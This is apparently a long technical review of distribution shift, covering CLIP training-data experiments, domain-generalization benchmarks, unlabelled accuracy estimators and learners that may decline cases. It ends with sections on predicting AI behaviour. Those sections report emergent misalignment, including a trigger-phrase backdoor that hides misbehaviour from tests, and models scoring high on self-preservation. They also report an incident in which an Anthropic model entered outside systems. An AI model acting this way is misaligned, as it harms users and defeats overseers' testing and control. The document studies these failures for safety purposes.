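| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
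| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half. Adding only renditions to the photographs restored it (second row), so the higher accuracy did not require the many images in the random sample that fit neither category.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". Their results support the weaker claim that pretraining helps with shifts within the domain of photographs and helps somewhat with shifts outside it. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of categories, so the model carried something over from photographs. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. On new collections of photographs, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the ones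 trained on everything.

It is harder to say whether the result applies to much larger models. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of equal size. This ratio was about the same at 4 million images as at 57 million, which gives some reason to expect it to persist. But commercial training sets are many times larger, and the experiment used one of the smaller versions of CLIP.

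If CLIP labels sketches well because its training data included similar images, that is good enough for someone who only wants to label sketches. The reason it works matters when the web contains little of the target data, such as slides from a hospital that has never published any.

### When similar training data are not enough

Looking for training images that resemble the new ones seems to be a poor way to judge coverage. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) used five standard datasets, adapting CLIP models to some domains and testing them on others. For each test image, they found the most similar image in a collection of 400 million, and the degree of similarity only weakly predicted accuracy.

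How closely the pretrained model matched an image to its correct label before adaptation was a much better predictor of accuracy. Accuracy was close to zero for images with a poor match and close to perfect for those with a good one. This is partly expected, because a model that already matches an image to the right label has more or less classified it. The more useful finding is that adaptation barely helped with the poorly matched images, on which every method that Teterwak and colleagues tried did poorly.

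In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of targets by adapting CLIP to ImageNet and evaluating it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by combining how unusual its images looked with how unfamiliar its categories were. Adaptation helped less on more distant datasets (r = −0.756), and on the most distant ones, models that had retrained all their parameters did worse than the original CLIP. The gain was correlated with how unfamiliar the categories were (r = −0.608) but barely with how unusual the images looked (r = −0.099). A hospital that checks only whether its slides look like the training slides could therefore miss the more important difference, such as a type of tumour that the training hospitals never labelled.

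They also tried to make CLIP forget a domain without retraining it from scratch. They trained it further so that images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and clip art, became indistinguishable from random noise in its representations. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, compared with 49.7% for a model given only the training on captioned images.

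This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment. Adding the forgetting procedure to ordinary training also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 52.0% to 48.8%, so it probably did some general damage as well as removing knowledge of the domain. A model that has forgotten sketches may also differ from one that never saw any.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the dangerous shifts

If real shifts often turned a useful cue into a misleading one, models that do better on familiar data should sometimes do worse on new data, because they would have learned the cue more thoroughly. This rarely happens on benchmarks. That may be because such shifts are rare, or because the benchmarks don't include them.

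In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Roughly, the spurious cue must reverse or become much less informative in the new setting (*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper). They found that most of the leading datasets still show the linear pattern, so a good score on one of these is little evidence that a model would cope if a cue became misleading.

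Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model would still score well in a new hospital where treated patients also have tubes, but it would fail on new patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, and they are the ones who need it.

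Benchmarks with the linear pattern can fairly be called "misspecified" when they are used to test resistance to misleading cues, but they still have a use. An estimate of how models do on typical shifts would be too pessimistic if it left out every dataset where the cues stay reliable. Nobody has a random sample of real shifts, and Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because they caused large drops in performance. We therefore can't use any of these collections to estimate how often a hospital will meet a harmful shift.

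### Averages that hide failing groups

A single target can also contain both kinds of shift. For example, classifier A might do better than classifier B at one hospital, and both might then be used on 1,000 patients at a new one. On 770 of these patients, A is right 70% of the time and B 72%. On the other 230, A is right 95% of the time and B 70%. Overall, A is right about 76% of the time and B about 72%, so A looks like the better choice even though it is less accurate on the group of 770.

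Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups like the 770. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images each one classified correctly. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy correlated most negatively with their accuracy on familiar data. They found the subsets using some of the models and checked them with others, to guard against patterns specific to the models used in the search.

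The largest effect was in chest X-rays. Models trained on four collections and tested on a fifth showed a correlation of 0.86 over all 71,433 target images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In the tumour dataset, subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 27% of the patches from one new hospital and 41% of those from another. In a dataset of object pictures in different artistic styles, such subsets made up only about 6% of the pictures.

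The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty or bad labels can't explain the reversal. The effect weakened but remained when the search and the check used different families of networks.

These subsets are still worst cases of a kind, because the procedure uses every model's errors to search for the least favourable group. It shows that such a group exists, but not that a doctor could recognize its members or that the next hospital will have mainly patients like them. In the X-ray data, the selected patients differed in sex, race and some clinical findings, but nobody has been able to describe what the selected tumour patches share. A negative correlation means that choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar data is the wrong policy for that group. It doesn't mean that models fail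 on the group, and all of them did better than chance on the tumour subsets.

Large vision-language models like CLIP, used without further training, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the same subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign of robustness. The models had not trained specifically on the source hospitals, so the "familiar" images might be as new to them as the others. Or, since the datasets are public, the models might have seen all of the images.

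### Special training methods and newer models

Special training methods have usually added little to standard training. The first check's finding that none of them reliably beats it rests on *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine methods on seven datasets. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes most methods as no better than simple baselines. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), standard training and one of the best-known alternatives were within half a percentage point of each other on average on three datasets, while the paper's proposed method gained roughly two to four points. Much larger gains are possible when a known cue misleads and the method has some information about the target. *Distributionally Robust Classification for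 Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a small number of unlabelled target images and reports a 38.9-point improvement over standard training on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, although some rival methods did worse than standard training there. These results roughly fit the lower bounds in the first check, which leave room for methods that use knowledge of a particular problem.

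Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Nobody seems to have repeated the removal experiment with a frontier model, which would require training one from scratch on data whose contents its developers know in detail. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites the CLIP result as still valid and calls true out-of-distribution generalization an open challenge, but it is about a training method and doesn't test whether the best current models have the same limitation.

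The nearest evidence on more recent multimodal models comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which trained two open models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images containing some types of misleading cue and tested them on images containing other types. Training on more types improved their performance on the unseen ones, so the models learned something general about ignoring cues. However, their accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because many of the cues they had learned to ignore are useful there.

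OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, made by simulating deployment, may be more relevant evidence for current deployed language models. But they cover shifts from one period of ordinary conversation to the next, so they are weak evidence about an agent with new tools.

### Judging whether the next hospital is like the others

Benchmark results can be used to estimate how a model will do on shifts like the ones tested. As with training hospitals, the number of shifts usually matters more than the number of examples from each. Suppose the hospitals already tested and the next one are all random draws from the same source. The model's score at the next hospital is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so after k hospitals, the chance that it is the lowest yet is 1/(k + 1). On this assumption, the tumour classifier, which scored 67.3% at the harder of two new hospitals, has a one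 in three chance of scoring lower than that at a third. The chance of a new lowest score would fall to one in twenty only after tests at 19 hospitals.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends first on how the new hospital differs from the tested ones. Someone who knows the laboratory can list the new hospital's scanner, stains, patients and rules for marking tumours, and compare each with the range among the tested hospitals. If the hospital's scanner is new but two of the tested hospitals used the same model, the record applies fairly well. If the new hospital wants to use the classifier on tissue frozen during surgery, and every tested slide came from tissue preserved in wax, the record hardly applies, however many hospitals it includes.

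How the hospital chooses cases for the model matters too. A clinic that sends only the slides its own pathologists couldn't agree on is selecting for difficulty, which is closely related to the model's weaknesses. The argument that a random shift will probably miss those weaknesses then no longer applies.

Next, someone should ask which cues the classifier could be using and whether any of them will change. For the chest X-rays, this means scoring patients with a collapsed lung and no tube separately from the rest. The group has to be large enough to give a reliable score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores greatly overestimated test performance when most of the datasets had only two validation examples from each minority group. A model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting two yes/no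 cases right. If a developer tries 20 such models, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%.

It also helps to train the classifier several times with different random starting points, holding out each training hospital in turn. If versions that do equally well on familiar slides score from 50% to 95% on the held-out hospital, accuracy on familiar slides can't be used to predict accuracy at a new hospital, and the hospital adopting the classifier should ask for results from the exact version it will receive. For a pretrained model, the held-out slides should be unpublished, since otherwise a good score may only reflect coverage of those slides in the pretraining data.

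When the new hospital differs in a way that none of the tested ones did, more results from the tested ones won't help much. Testing the classifier on 300 labelled patches from the new hospital, each from a different patient chosen at random, would measure its accuracy there to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence.

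## What can be promised without labels from the new setting

A hospital that has no labels for its own slides usually has plenty of unlabelled slides. These can't support a guarantee of low error on every slide, but the hospital could ask for something weaker, such as an estimate of the classifier's accuracy or a guarantee that excludes cases where the classifier abstains.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

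Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift is, in general, no easier than training a good classifier. Suppose we know the training distribution perfectly, including its labels, and know how often each input occurs in the target distribution. Then we can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if our assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between input and label in the target.

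If only one relation is possible, we can calculate the error. If relations A and B both remain possible, they disagree about how probable a tumour is for some patches. Suppose a classifier answers "tumour" on the patches where a tumour is less probable under A than under B, and "healthy" where it is more probable. Its error is higher under A, but the unlabelled patches look the same either way.

It follows that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and *label shift*, in which the proportions of the labels change but the inputs with each label look the same. Under label shift, a new hospital might see fewer tumours, but they would look like the tumours at other hospitals.

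Suppose half the training patches are tumours, and a classifier answers "tumour" whenever it finds crowded nuclei. It finds them in 90% of tumours and 30% of healthy patches, so its error at the training hospitals is 20%. At the new hospital it finds them in 36% of patches. The same observation leads to two different error rates:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 75% of patches with crowded nuclei are tumours, and 12.5% of those without | 90% of tumours have crowded nuclei, and 30% of healthy patches |
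| Tumours at the new hospital | 35% of patches | 10% of patches |
| Healthy patches called tumours | 9% of all patches | 27% of all patches |
| Missed tumours | 8% of all patches | 1% of all patches |
| Error rate | 17% | 28% |

More unlabelled patches would only confirm the 36%. Outside knowledge could settle the question, because a pathologist may well know whether tumours make up closer to 35% or 10% of the hospital's patches. If neither assumption holds, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

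Some classifiers have the same error rate under both assumptions. If the classifier had found crowded nuclei in 80% of tumours and 20% of healthy patches, its error would be 20% under either one. Garg and colleagues write that the two error rates always differ in their own version of the example, but their proof contains a sign error.

### How well the estimators work

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates error from a network's confidence in each answer. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. It then estimates the error rate on new cases as the share that fall below the same threshold. If a classifier is wrong on 3.4% of familiar patches and 20% of the new ones fall below the threshold, ATC predicts an error rate of 20% on the new patches.

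This assumes that the threshold carries over to the new setting. In tests with one network, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts from ImageNet. They were off by 7 to 18 points when familiar categories contained unfamiliar types, such as a new breed in the category "dog".

Other estimators make other assumptions. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled cases that are more common in the target, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume the relation between input and label stays the same. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct a model's confidence separately for each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for relying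 only on the model under evaluation, whose outputs become less reliable under shift, and adds a foundation model as another source of evidence. These assumptions may be better, but the proposition applies to them too.

The broadest comparison is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests ten estimators on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it measures the rank correlation between an estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the estimator ranks the models correctly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. Yu and colleagues count an estimator as effective if its correlation is above 0.7. The table shows three of the stronger estimators on eight of the datasets. "Agreement" is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COTT compares a model's predicted labels with the labels of familiar data.

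| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective estimators (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial blur, noise and the like | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tumour patches from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
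| Birds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Hair colour in portraits, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most estimators do well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most, but many do badly on natural shifts. Agreement relies on a pattern closely related to the linear relation between accuracies. That relation does not hold on the tumour patches, so it is not surprising that Agreement fails there. An estimator called Dispersion worked well on the tumour patches (0.75) but ranked models in almost the reverse order on a dataset of online comments (−0.85). A hospital without labels would have no obvious way to tell whether an estimator was working or failing on its own data.

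The last three rows are the most worrying. In each, the test set is a subgroup for which a usually reliable cue is misleading. Most blond people in the portrait training data are women, so models learn to treat being male as a sign of not being blond. They then misclassify blond men with high confidence, and an estimator based on confidence overestimates their accuracy. Someone who used COTT to choose a model for such a group would tend to choose one of the worst.

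Yu and colleagues tested whether subgroups are hard even without a strong misleading cue. They split another dataset by category to get such subgroups, and the five estimators they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the explanation that misleading cues cause the failure, although the comparison uses different images.

Even if the estimates ranked models perfectly, a hospital couldn't rely on them to predict how many tumours a classifier will miss, because they could all be 20 points too high. The estimators seem useful for choosing between models under shifts similar to those where they have already worked, but they are a poor substitute for a few hundred labels when a model may be relying on a misleading cue.

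### Declining individual cases

More can be promised about a learner that doesn't have to answer every case. Suppose the correct rule is "yes above some threshold", and in the training data the highest example labelled no is 5.1 and the lowest labelled yes is 5.2. Every threshold that fits these data gives the same answers outside the gap between 5.1 and 5.2. A learner that declines cases inside the gap therefore makes no errors, wherever the new cases come from. An adversary could still make it decline every new case by putting them all in the gap.

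Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, extend this idea to any class of rules with finite VC dimension. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled examples from the target distribution Q. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will answer. *PQ learning* requires two quantities to be small:

- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that the learner declines a new case from the training distribution
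- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that it answers a case from the target distribution and gets it wrong.

P and Q can be any distributions, even ones with no inputs in common. But a single rule from the known class must give the correct labels in both, so this is covariate shift with no limit on how much the input distributions differ.

For some classes of rules, the learner needs the unlabelled cases. Suppose the correct answer is yes inside some interval and no outside it, and every training example is labelled no. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training examples, so a learner that declined whenever the answer was uncertain would decline almost everything. With the unlabelled cases, it can decline only in gaps that contain more than, say, ten new cases and answer no elsewhere. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors.

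The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier h, then searches the class for another rule that fits the training data but disagrees with h on many of the new cases. If it finds one, it abstains on every input where the two disagree, and it repeats the search on the remaining cases until it finds no such rule. The correct rule also fits the training data, so if it still disagreed with h on many of the remaining cases, the search would have continued. Therefore h must be right on nearly all of them. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, which is why it rarely abstains on new cases from the same source.

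If the cell-shape rule and the stain-colour rule both fit the training hospitals' patches, Rejectron could decline to classify patches from the new hospital on which the two rules disagree. The guarantee for rural clinics in the first check, from Dwork and colleagues, instead applies to a predictor that answers every case, and ensures only that it does about as well as the worst surviving rule.

With n labelled and n unlabelled examples and VC dimension d, the rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε\*, with probability 1 − δ, where

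ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows about 10% rejections and 20% errors. With ten million examples of each kind, these fall to about 1.2% and 2.3%. For a modern network, whose VC dimension may be in the millions, the bound is useless at these sample sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as many examples.

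### What declining costs

The guarantee limits rejections on the training distribution, but the hospital cares about rejections among its own patients. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on the target in general, because the target may have little in common with the training data. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. If a new scanner produces only images that never occur under P, this distance is 1, and the learner may reject every image.

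The guarantee is stronger for familiar inputs. Some patches are at most five times as common at the new hospital as in training. If the learner declines 1% of training cases, the patches it declines from this group make up at most 5% of the new hospital's cases.

A buyer should also check which cases the error rate is measured over. PQ learning counts errors as a share of all target cases, including those the learner declines to answer. If the learner declines 90% of cases and has an error rate of 5%, half of the answers it gives could be wrong.

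Imperfect labels make the trade-off worse. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of cases in both settings, no learner can guarantee that rejections and errors will both be below 5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known bound for efficient algorithms. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each setting and the learner may reject 10% of training cases, the bound on errors is about 21%. Allowing the learner to reject 20% lowers the bound to about 11%.

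Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters, then replaced half the test cases with either capitals or thousands of near-copies of letters the classifier had got wrong. With a suitable parameter setting, the method made few errors and rejected few familiar letters. SelectiveNet, whose rejection rule doesn't use the new cases, did well on the capitals but failed on the near-copies.

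They also warn against using the method where declining to classify a case is harmful. If a classifier trained mostly on one group of patients declines most cases from another, collecting data from the second group is a better remedy.

### Rejecting the whole dataset

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the new dataset as a whole. It sees labelled training examples and unlabelled target examples, then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

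- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the target is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, it accepts.

In the threshold example, the learner would measure what share of the new cases fall between 5.1 and 5.2. If 1% do, any threshold that fits the training data has an error of at most 1% on the new cases, so the learner can accept. If 40% do, it rejects.

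For more complicated rules, the learner compares the two datasets' averages of the features and of products of a few features. It rejects if these differ too much and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. This works when two polynomials, one always above the correct rule and one always below it, are close together on the training distribution. If the averages match, the polynomials are also close on the target distribution.

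The guarantee would be of little use if a learner met both conditions by accepting only when there is no shift. An efficient learner can't be that strict in general, because checking that two distributions are identical can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. It has to check only the differences that could matter, so it will accept some shifted datasets. The early tests could still reject a whole dataset over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, up to a total variation distance proportional to ε.

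When no rule fits both settings perfectly, the guarantee depends on λ, the smallest sum of training error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid an error that grows with λ. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ can't generally be estimated without target labels.

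Suppose a new hospital's patches look exactly like the old hospital's, but its pathologists draw tumour edges differently and so label 10% of the patches the opposite way. Completeness still requires the learner to accept. But λ is at least 10%, because any rule that is right about a disputed patch in one hospital is wrong about it in the other. A certificate from such a test therefore gives no information about concept shift.

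Earlier guarantees allowed an error of λ, plus the error of the best rule on the training data, plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the middle term. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases in each setting, the bound falls from about 15% to about 10%.

### Where the guarantees are practical

Efficient algorithms exist for some simple classes of functions when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution. The table gives their running times in terms of d, the number of features. A *halfspace* is a rule that answers yes on one side of a flat boundary. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the result for networks, which applies to predicting numbers.

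| Rules | Training inputs | What the learner may decline | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Standardized and log-concave (for example, normal) | The whole dataset | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Klivans and colleagues |
| All halfspaces, if one fits perfectly | Standard normal | The whole dataset or single cases | d to a power of order log(1/ε) | Goel and colleagues |
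| Decision trees of size s | Independent fair coin tosses | The whole dataset or single cases | d to a power of order log(s/ε) | Goel and colleagues |
| Fixed functions of a few halfspaces | Standardized and log-concave | Single cases | Polynomial in d, for fixed error and rejection rates | Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, without heavy tails | The whole dataset | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) |

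The conditions on the training inputs appear to be necessary for efficient learning. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient learner that rejects whole datasets can be converted into one that declines single cases. Researchers already had strong reasons to think that declining single cases is intractable in this setting, even for halfspaces, and those reasons now extend to rejecting whole datasets. Halfspaces become efficiently learnable again if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target cases.

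Tissue images don't follow a normal distribution, and an image classifier is far more complicated than anything in the table. At present, these results can't certify the tumour classifier or a language model.

### Whether these results refute the impossibility theorems

The impossibility theorems don't contradict Rejectron's guarantee, because they concern learners that must answer every case, and Rejectron can decline. In the ten-input example, all 16 rules that fit the training labels are permitted, so if the new cases are spread evenly over the four unseen inputs, Rejectron declines all four. It avoids errors there by not making the predictions that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, it can't make reliably.

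But the results do show that adversarial labels are harder to guard against than adversarial inputs. If an adversary chooses the target inputs, the learner can still limit its errors by declining to answer. For example, the hospital that sends thousands of copies of one misclassified patch would defeat a learner that has to answer, while Rejectron would detect the cluster and decline it. No similar defence exists against an adversary who chooses the labels. Every guarantee here assumes that some rule in a known class does well in both settings, and unlabelled data can't confirm that. A hospital that has to classify every case needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the amount of shift.

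The impossibility theorems are more useful than their critics allow because they can help buyers decide what to ask a supplier. A supplier who claims that a classifier is safe under any shift should be able to say how many cases it will decline to classify and why the labels should mean the same thing at a new hospital.

The idea behind Rejectron can also help without its guarantee. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on it to create a statistical test for whether a shift is harmful. A hospital could train several classifiers that do equally well on familiar slides but rely on different features, and send a pathologist the new patches on which they disagree. The pathologist's labels would help show which classifiers to discard. The labels wouldn't measure overall accuracy at the hospital, because the disputed patches are not a random sample, and they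 wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the classifiers share.

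## Predicting an AI system's behaviour in situations it was not tested in

A hospital that is unsure about a classifier can test it on a few hundred of its own slides, labelled by a pathologist, before relying on it. The developer of an agent can't collect such a sample, because nobody knows in advance which tools, people and mistakes the agent will encounter. Behavioural tests alone can't establish what the agent will do in those situations, as the third check showed. Developers therefore have to assume some regularity in how training shapes behaviour to predict what the agent will do, and researchers have begun to measure which regularities exist.

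### Training on one value and measuring the others

Developers train language models to follow values such as honesty, which can have side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The paper tests whether such effects can be predicted before training.

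Researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They trained many copies of four open base models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, each copy on a single value. Some copies learned from pairs of responses in which one followed the value more closely than the other, and others learned from example responses that followed it.

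The copies then faced scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For example, honesty might favour telling a grieving relative something painful, while kindness might favour keeping quiet. Let a be the base model's average score for acting on kindness, from 0 to 1, and a′ the score of the copy trained on honesty. The effect of honesty training on kindness is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

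A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. With 49 trained values and 66 measured ones, there are about 3,200 effects to predict for each base model and training method.

The most successful forecasts used the base model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. One method compares the activations on responses that follow a value with those on responses that oppose it. The difference gives a direction for that value. The method predicts that training on one value will strengthen another more if their directions are similar.

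The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects of training for one value on another, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. The highest correlation a similarity score could reach was about 0.89, because the score is the same in both directions and the real effects are not. For example, honesty training may change kindness more than kindness training changes honesty.

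If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means the method picks the larger of two effects about 65% of the time. The rate would be 52% for the descriptions and 86% for a method at the ceiling.

The side effects of training therefore have some structure, and part of it can be seen beforehand, which counts against treating every possible continuation as equally likely. But someone who read a developer's list of values and reasoned from the meaning of the words would have predicted these side effects barely better than chance. The experiment also measured every value with the same kind of written dilemma, so it doesn't show that a value learned this way would persist through ten hours of work with real tools.

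### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of unexpected generalization, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. This spread from a narrow fault to bad behaviour in general is called *emergent misalignment*.

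The broad misbehaviour disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model misbehaved broadly when the phrase was present and rarely otherwise, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

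Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results very surprising. Explanations followed within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activations in misaligned models that is also strong on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model had already learned from its pretraining text what such characters are like, and training on insecure code made it act more like one.

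*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, examines why a model trained on bad medical advice learns to give bad advice on other subjects too. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to give bad advice generally, a solution that fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable. Both behaviours fit the training data, but the model's inductive bias favoured the general one.

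These explanations fit the first position, since they describe a regular process that researchers can look for in other models. But they came after the discovery. Someone asked in 2024 what training a model on insecure code would do would probably have said that the model would write insecure code. Emergent misalignment is a reason to expect narrow training to cause broad changes, but it is less useful for predicting the next case, which may depend on an association nobody has thought of.

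### Whether good behaviour comes as a package

If models that behave well in some ways tend to behave well in others, a developer can learn something about untested behaviour from tested behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including admitting uncertainty, resisting attempts to override their instructions and accepting correction. It used 904 scenarios in which behaving well usually has a drawback. In one, the model has correctly criticized a business plan, and the user claims expert credentials to make it back down. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and on a sample of 50 scenarios its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

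Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the rest, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Self-preservation was the main exception. Models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general.

The pattern resembles the linear relation between accuracies in image classification and has a similar weakness, because it holds across models, whose average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. A company that puts more effort into safety training will probably improve many behaviours at once, which could explain the whole pattern even if honesty and accepting correction were unconnected within any one model. The result is therefore better evidence for ranking models than for predicting that a particular model will behave well in a new way. It also comes from conversations that used only simulated tools, if any. If real tools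 made every model behave worse, all the scores could fall while the ranking stayed the same.

### The same weights in different systems

The trained weights are only one part of a deployed system. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write its behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, C is the context (its users, tasks and human oversight) and S is the *scaffolding*, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and interface around the model. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The clinics get different behaviour from identical weights, so no test of the weights alone could tell them apart.

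This leaves open how much scaffolding matters in practice, so Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with three leading models and four scaffolds. Raters judged 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold each one used. The most explicit scaffold, which told the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

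This experiment suggests that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, though it had only about 15 transcripts per combination. If so, developers can't test models and scaffolds separately and add up the results. They would need to test the combination they will deploy, and repeat the test when either part changes.

Even routine scaffolding can affect how a model assesses its situation. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. In September 2026, Anthropic replayed the record of one of the incidents in which its models entered outside systems, pausing at many points to ask the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might affect anything real. For a long stretch before the second summary, almost none of the answers acknowledged that they might. Just after it, about 40% did, although neither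 the model's weights nor the outside world had changed.

### Replays of the break-ins

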